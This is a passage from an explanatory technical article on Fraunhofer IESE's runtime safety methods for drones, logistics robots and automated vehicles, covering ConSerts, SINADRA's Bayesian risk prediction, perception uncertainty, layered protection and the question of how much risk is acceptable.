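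ConSerts have the clearest role in the spoofing test, in which an attacker sends false messages to divert a drone from its route. Nikolaou and colleagues report that software monitoring the network traffic detected the attack immediately. The ConSerts then switched to collaborative localisation, in which nearby drones find the drone under attack with their cameras, estimate its distance and calculate its position. The drone landed safely without satellite positioning. Runtime evidence can therefore include signs of an attack, which partly answers the concern about forged messages. However, this protects only against attacks that the software detects, and the team gives no rates for missed attacks or false alarms.

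Nikolaou and colleagues used both simulators and real drones, but they do not say which results came from which, or how many times they ran each test. They also compared a full set of techniques with none of them, so the results do not show how much ConSerts contributed. SafeDrones, a reliability model, calculated the probability of failure. SafeML, which compares camera images with the detector's training images, contributed to the uncertainty estimate, as did SINADRA, which estimates how serious it would be to miss a person. ConSerts connected these estimates to actions. To measure the contribution of ConSerts, researchers would have to keep all the estimates and replace only the ConSerts, for example with ordinary hand-written rules.

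### Use in industry and in standards

Fraunhofer IESE also adapted its process for ConSerts and SINADRA to the needs of the Japanese company Hitachi and tried it on mobile robots in logistics. It evaluated the resulting software and predicted that the robots would spend 20 per cent less time moving in some scenarios that involve people. This prediction is for the two techniques together, and the reduction was not measured in a working warehouse. CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, likewise lists SESAME's benefits for industry as expected impact.

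Fraunhofer IESE's page offering ConSerts to companies mentions no certified product that uses them and no standard that has adopted them. The related DDI has been used in development work on cars. Klöss, Bohara and colleagues (2025), in *MANNHEIM*, report on AutoDevSafeOps, a three-year German project that produced more than 80 methods and tools for updating car software safely. IESE helped develop a tool that builds DDIs from existing engineering models. It also worked on an analysis that updates a DDI based on a software change and any violations of safety indicators.

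None of the building blocks in the project's catalogue is called a ConSert. The closest is a method from researchers in Ingolstadt for generating runtime monitors from contracts, which state what a component assumes and guarantees. AutoDevSafeOps mainly addresses software that a manufacturer changes after sale, whereas ConSerts address machines that connect to unknown systems. A car maker can use a DDI for its own updates without waiting for competitors to agree on a common vocabulary, which may explain why this part of IESE's work has been easier to bring into industry.

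Existing standards are a further obstacle. Adler and Feth, who work for IESE and the sensor manufacturer SICK, acknowledge that machine-readable assurance cases conflict with traditional standards in industrial automation. Engineers in this field usually protect people with dedicated devices, mainly sensors that evaluate their data in a fixed way. A scanner that stops a robot whenever someone enters its zone fits this practice better than one that supplies a time guarantee, which other machines then use to set their speed.

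Schneider and colleagues' baler example, IESE's robot-cell handbook and the drone study all lack a comparison of accident or hazard rates with and without ConSerts. Such a comparison would be difficult even with products on the market. A safety function at Performance Level d, as in the robot cell, must average less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Demonstrating this from operation alone with 95 per cent confidence would require a hundred robots to run continuously for more than three years without such a failure. Deliberately causing faults would take much less time. Engineers could disable sensors, delay messages and falsify data, then count how often a monitor still granted a guarantee that no longer held.

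## Judging the danger of the situation in automated driving

With a ConSert, a vehicle can determine what it can currently guarantee, but the danger of losing a guarantee depends on the situation. If an automated car stops recognising pedestrians, the fault may do no harm on an empty road but could kill a child outside a school. Engineers can write a few such distinctions into a ConSert, as they did for the baler that may run fully automatically only in suitable areas. However, they have to list each one in advance, and road layouts, weather, speeds and other people's intentions combine in too many ways to list.

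In *Dynamic Behavior Risk Assessment for Autonomous Systems*, Feth (2020) concludes that engineers cannot analyse all the behaviour of a self-driving vehicle during development, because the vehicle will meet situations that nobody thought of. It therefore has to do part of the risk assessment itself while driving.

### A control loop beside the driving function

IESE's scheme for this is dynamic risk management, which Schneider and colleagues compare to the way a person operates a dangerous machine. The vehicle repeats four steps:

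1. It monitors its surroundings, its own condition and information from other systems.
2. It analyses its abilities and its situation. Dynamic capability assessment, which can use ConSerts, determines what the vehicle and its partners can guarantee. Dynamic risk assessment estimates how likely an accident is in the current situation and how severe it would be.
3. It plans how to stay safe while performing as well as possible, for example by choosing a lower speed.
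4. It carries out the plan.

This loop runs alongside the normal driving function and adjusts the parameters of that function's safety rules, which engineers would otherwise fix during development. Schneider and colleagues give the example of RSS, the driving rules behind the platoon's safe-distance formula. People break these rules quite often in ordinary driving, so a car that always obeys them can be overly cautious without necessarily being safer.

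Suppose two cars travel at 120 km/h. The follower needs 0.5 seconds to react, may accelerate at 1 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 6 m/s². If the follower's designers assume that the car in front can brake at 8 m/s², the formula requires a gap of about 43 metres. If, according to the risk assessment, the car in front will not brake harder than 6.5 m/s² in the current traffic, 27 metres is enough.

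A risk assessment can also require more caution than a fixed rule. *Ensuring Safe Autonomy* (Wolf, 2024) describes a car that follows another at the distance RSS requires. The car in front approaches a broken-down truck and changes lanes at the last moment without braking. The follower in the example above needs 112 metres to stop, so it could not stop within a gap of 43 metres. Wolf argues that a safe car would consider the wider situation and react to the truck earlier. To do so, it would have to detect the truck or some other sign of it, such as traffic moving out of the lane.

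### Measuring risk from distance and speed

The usual measures of collision risk come from physics. Time to collision is the distance to another vehicle divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. Time headway is the same distance divided by the car's own speed. A car travelling at 20 metres per second, 30 metres behind another travelling at 15 metres per second, has a time to collision of 6 seconds and a time headway of 1.5 seconds.

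In *Dynamic Risk Assessment for Vehicles of Higher Automation Levels by Deep Learning* (2018), Feth, Akram and colleagues tested whether a neural network could estimate such a measure directly from camera images. They took the images from the computer game *Grand Theft Auto V* because enough images would have been hard to collect from real driving. Two simulated cameras, 16 cm apart, provided information about distance. A separate program calculated the risk of each scene from the time headway, and the network learned to predict the result. Removing faulty image pairs left 106,170 scenes. The team counted a scene as critical if the headway was below 1.5 seconds.

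| Network's answer | Critical scenes | Uncritical scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 67,052 | 19,069 |
| Uncritical | 9,737 | 10,312 |

The network classified 72.87 per cent of scenes correctly, but labelling every scene critical would have been correct in 72.3 per cent. The network missed about one in eight critical scenes and raised a false alarm in 65 per cent of the uncritical ones. These counts include the scenes it was trained on, so its accuracy on new images could be lower. Feth and colleagues judged the method far from usable in a safety-critical system.

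The team found that a major cause was the risk program counting vehicles beside the car, which the cameras could not see. The network's estimates were also too imprecise for the task. Its typical error on the test images was about 0.12 on the team's risk scale from 0 to 1, where a headway of 1.5 seconds corresponds to about 0.03.

In his thesis, Feth instead rated collision risk with explicit measures of controllability and severity. According to Schneider and colleagues, these measures had to work in any situation, so they left out road layout, lighting, weather, traffic rules and the way road users react to one another. Human drivers rely on this kind of information to anticipate what others will do.

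### How SINADRA predicts what others will do

Reich and Trapp (2020) proposed SINADRA (Situation-Aware Dynamic Risk Assessment), a framework that adds this information. Its core is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows lead from causes to effects and a table gives the probability of each effect for every combination of its causes. When the vehicle observes some of the variables, software updates the probabilities of the others.

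A year later, *Towards a Software Component to Perform Situation-Aware Dynamic Risk Assessment* (Reich, Wellstein and colleagues, 2021) presented an open-source program. It first determines what kind of situation the vehicle is in, then uses a Bayesian network to predict what another road user intends to do. It generates possible movements and their probabilities from these intentions, and finally rates the resulting risk.

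In an example with invented numbers, 1 per cent of pedestrians at the kerb step into the road in front of a car. Half of those who step out first look at a bus on the other side, but only 5 per cent of those who stay do so. This cue is therefore ten times more likely when someone is about to step out. Of 2,000 pedestrians, 20 step out, and 10 of them show the cue. Of the 1,980 who stay, 99 show it. If the car detects the cue, the probability that the pedestrian will step out is therefore 10 in 109, or about 9 per cent. Without the cue, it is about 0.5 per cent.

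The car can now rate its planned behaviour. If it drives at 50 km/h, reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s², it will hit a pedestrian who steps out 15 metres ahead at about 29 km/h. At 30 km/h, it stops after 8.5 metres. Slowing down when the cue appears removes this danger, and the car can keep its speed otherwise.

But 0.5 per cent is still far too high. A car that slowed only for pedestrians who showed the cue would hit about one in 190 of the others. The car would be justified in keeping its speed only if the network showed that stepping out is extremely rare, and engineers need a lot of data to estimate such small probabilities.

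The network's arrows matter as much as its numbers because they show which cues are related. Suppose the car detects a second cue that is also ten times more likely before someone steps out. The probability rises from 9 to about 50 per cent if the two cues are independent evidence, but stays at 9 per cent if the second always accompanies the first. A network that treats related cues as independent would be overconfident, and if the cues were reassuring, it would underestimate the danger.

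Engineers can build such a network from expert knowledge or from data. IESE, for example, developed a method that uses recorded motorway traffic to learn a network that predicts lane changes. Reich and Trapp also outline a process for assuring the network during development. Such a network is easier to assure than a neural network because an assessor can examine each arrow and probability table.

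Other researchers represent the same knowledge differently. In a doctoral thesis from Kaiserslautern, *Shifting Risk Assessment from Design Time to Runtime for Highly Automated Vehicles*, Haupt (2025) infers risk from safety rules and an ontology, a formal description of the things in a traffic scene and their relations. *LADRI* (2024) proposes machine learning in place of SINADRA's Bayesian network.

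### Tests in simulators, warehouses and a shuttle bus

Reich and colleagues demonstrated their program in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, where it estimated the risk that the vehicle in front would brake. This shows that the four steps work together in software. To learn whether the estimates are right, researchers have to compare them with what happens afterwards.

*ReSonAte*, a framework from outside IESE, calculates risk from diagrams that connect threats, protective measures and consequences. *ReSonAte* (2021) reports a strong correlation between the estimated likelihood of a collision and the collisions that occurred in the CARLA simulator. The calculations needed little computing power. A strong correlation means that the framework can tell more dangerous situations from less dangerous ones, but it doesn't establish that the probabilities are correct, because estimates that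 were always ten times too low would correlate just as well.

IESE has applied SINADRA outside the simulator mainly with Hitachi. In warehouses, a vehicle can use a worker's current task, or how people have moved at that spot before, to estimate whether the worker will cross its path. Rasmus Adler of IESE says in Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft's *On the road with autonomous vehicles* (2023) that the approach works "very well" in such simple environments, and that Hitachi planned to equip its driverless forklifts with it. The approach still needed further work for complex traffic at the time.

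The two organisations also tested an autonomous shuttle bus at pedestrian crossings. According to Fraunhofer IESE, the bus originally stopped for every pedestrian because it had to assume that any of them might suddenly run as fast as an Olympic champion. SINADRA allowed it to make more realistic assumptions about the people it detected. ConSerts determined what the bus could still do when its own functions turned out to be limited during operation. After tests in simulation and on a closed site at Hitachi in Japan, IESE reported that the bus no longer had to wait at a crossing for every pedestrian.

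Hitachi describes a vehicle test from the same collaboration in which the safety function switched according to how pedestrians behaved. When pedestrians frequently ran into the road, the vehicle stopped for them. As more of them kept to a walking pace, it switched to a less cautious function and stopped less often. A driver and an assistant were on board throughout.

The fact that most people follow the rules is weak evidence about what the next person will do, and that person may be a child chasing a ball. The vehicle must still recognise the child in time after switching to the less cautious function. A test on a closed site can show that the switch works, but it can hardly show how often the vehicle would misjudge someone. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the vehicle misjudges someone in fewer than one in 10,000 encounters, engineers would need about 30,000 encounters without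 an error.

A project by IESE and RRLab, the robotics laboratory at the university in Kaiserslautern, set out to integrate similar models into a shuttle bus for pedestrian zones. But in 2024, Wolf of IESE described integrating them into normal driving software as an open challenge.

### Doubt about what the sensors detect

Any risk estimate depends on perception, and automated vehicles usually use machine learning for much of it. If the software doesn't recognise a pedestrian, the Bayesian network can't predict that pedestrian's behaviour. IESE's architecture increases this dependence because the driving function and dynamic risk management use the same perception software.

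IESE therefore wants perception software to report how uncertain each result is. An uncertainty wrapper is software added around a machine-learned component to estimate how likely its output is to be wrong under the current conditions. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a camera system misreads one traffic sign in 1,000 in clear weather but one in 20 in fog. In fog, the wrapper would report an uncertainty of 5 per cent, and the car could slow down.

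Schneider and colleagues concede that the uncertainty is often so high that the vehicle would react too frequently. One remedy is to combine several images of the same object. If each of three images has a 5 per cent chance of being misread, and the errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is one in 8,000. But fog affects all three images, so the true figure could be much closer to 5 per cent.

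SafeML, one of the techniques in the drone trials, calculates a statistical distance between the live data and the training data. A large distance means that the component may not have learned to handle the current conditions. The distance is only indirect evidence of an error, because a network may classify an unfamiliar scene correctly, and an attacker can make it misread a traffic sign with changes so slight that the image still resembles the training data.

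Fraunhofer IKS, the Munich institute that Trapp heads, works on a related measure in its *CONTROL* project. Software measures in real time how much different sensors disagree and adapts the vehicle's control to the result. Comparing the sensors can reveal a fault in one of them, but not an object that all of them miss.

High uncertainty can affect both the capability assessment and the risk assessment. The capability assessment may rate the sensors as less reliable and increase the gap in a platoon, while the risk assessment may rate the situation as more dangerous. Schneider and colleagues say that engineers have to divide this work carefully. Otherwise the vehicle might react twice to the same uncertainty, or neither assessment might account for it.

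In *Dynamic risk assessment at intersections*, a master's thesis supervised at IESE, Koneti (2018) used ConSerts to determine whether the risk assessment could run and at which level of confidence. The vehicle used a risk estimate only if the systems supplying the inputs for that estimate could guarantee the necessary quality.

### Can a risk model carry responsibility for safety?

A mistaken estimate can remove a margin that the vehicle needs. In the motorway example, the follower reduced its gap from 43 to 27 metres based on an estimate that the car in front would brake at no more than 6.5 m/s². If the driver in front brakes at 8 m/s² for a deer, the follower hits the car at a relative speed of about 40 km/h. Schneider and colleagues call it an open research question whether safety measures for AI-based risk models can be as effective as those for conventional software, such as a ConSert's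 logic.

They propose layered protection. The outer layers may use sophisticated models that nobody can fully assure, but safety depends on a simple last layer built by conventional methods. Ideally, the outer layers work so well that the vehicle rarely needs the last one.

IESE developed the idea further with Fraunhofer IKS and the University of York in the LOPAAS project (Layers of Protection Architecture for Autonomous Systems). Fraunhofer IESE's *Autonomous systems require a paradigm shift in safety engineering* (2021) announced the project, which was funded by an internal Fraunhofer programme. IESE contributed dynamic risk management, IKS worked on perception and its uncertainties, and York worked on the safety argument. They studied robotaxis, shuttles, and software that drives private cars on well-mapped motorways in simple weather. Driving Vision News' *Lopaas* (2024) reported, shortly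 after the project's planned end, that the partners had developed a safety architecture for assessing a vehicle's options in real time. They intended the results to be used in standards.

Layered protection resolves the objection only if the risk model cannot weaken the last layer. Emergency braking would not prevent the collision with the car that brakes for a deer, because the follower is already braking as hard as the example allows and has too little room. The last layer would have to keep the gap at 43 metres or more. That would be safe, but the car would lose the benefit of the shorter gap. If the risk model is allowed to change the minimum distance, safety depends on it and it needs correspondingly high integrity.

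A risk model can still be useful in front of a fixed last layer. It can slow the car early when someone may step out, which makes the ride smoother because the car rarely has to brake hard. Slowing early also adds protection where the fixed rules are not strict enough, as with the hidden truck. But the risk model cannot deliver the full performance gain IESE expects from replacing worst-case assumptions.

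The layers must also fail independently. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes how common causes can make redundant components much less effective. Suppose two layers each fail on one journey in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both fail on one journey in a million. But if dense fog disables both on one journey in 10,000, the risk of both failing is at least a hundred times higher. A last layer that relied on the same cameras as the risk model would have this weakness. Feth and colleagues had earlier proposed adding a camera-based risk estimate to systems that use radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) because the sensors differ.

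### How much risk is acceptable

Even a perfect risk estimate would not determine how the car should behave, because someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable. With driver assistance, a human driver who can override the system provides a rough standard. Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues point out in *Risk Management Core* (2024) that automated driving has no comparable standard. European rules require manufacturers to define their own acceptance criteria, and ISO 26262 doesn't state how much risk remains at each of its integrity levels.

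Schneider and colleagues likewise say that the unsolved problems include choosing the relevant risk factors and a criterion that separates safe from unsafe situations. The criterion has to cover different time horizons, since a manoeuvre that avoids danger in the next second may create greater danger later. Wolf gives the example of an off-road vehicle on a slope that brakes for an obstacle, loses traction and begins to slide. It could then roll over, which might be more dangerous than hitting the obstacle.

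Such decisions also distribute risk between people. A car that moves away from a cyclist may get closer to oncoming traffic. A single risk figure does not show whose danger has increased. In a talk abstract published by SafeTRANS, a German association for safety in transport systems, Adler calls the rules for these choices "artificial morality" and says that researchers still need methods to align these rules with individual and social values.
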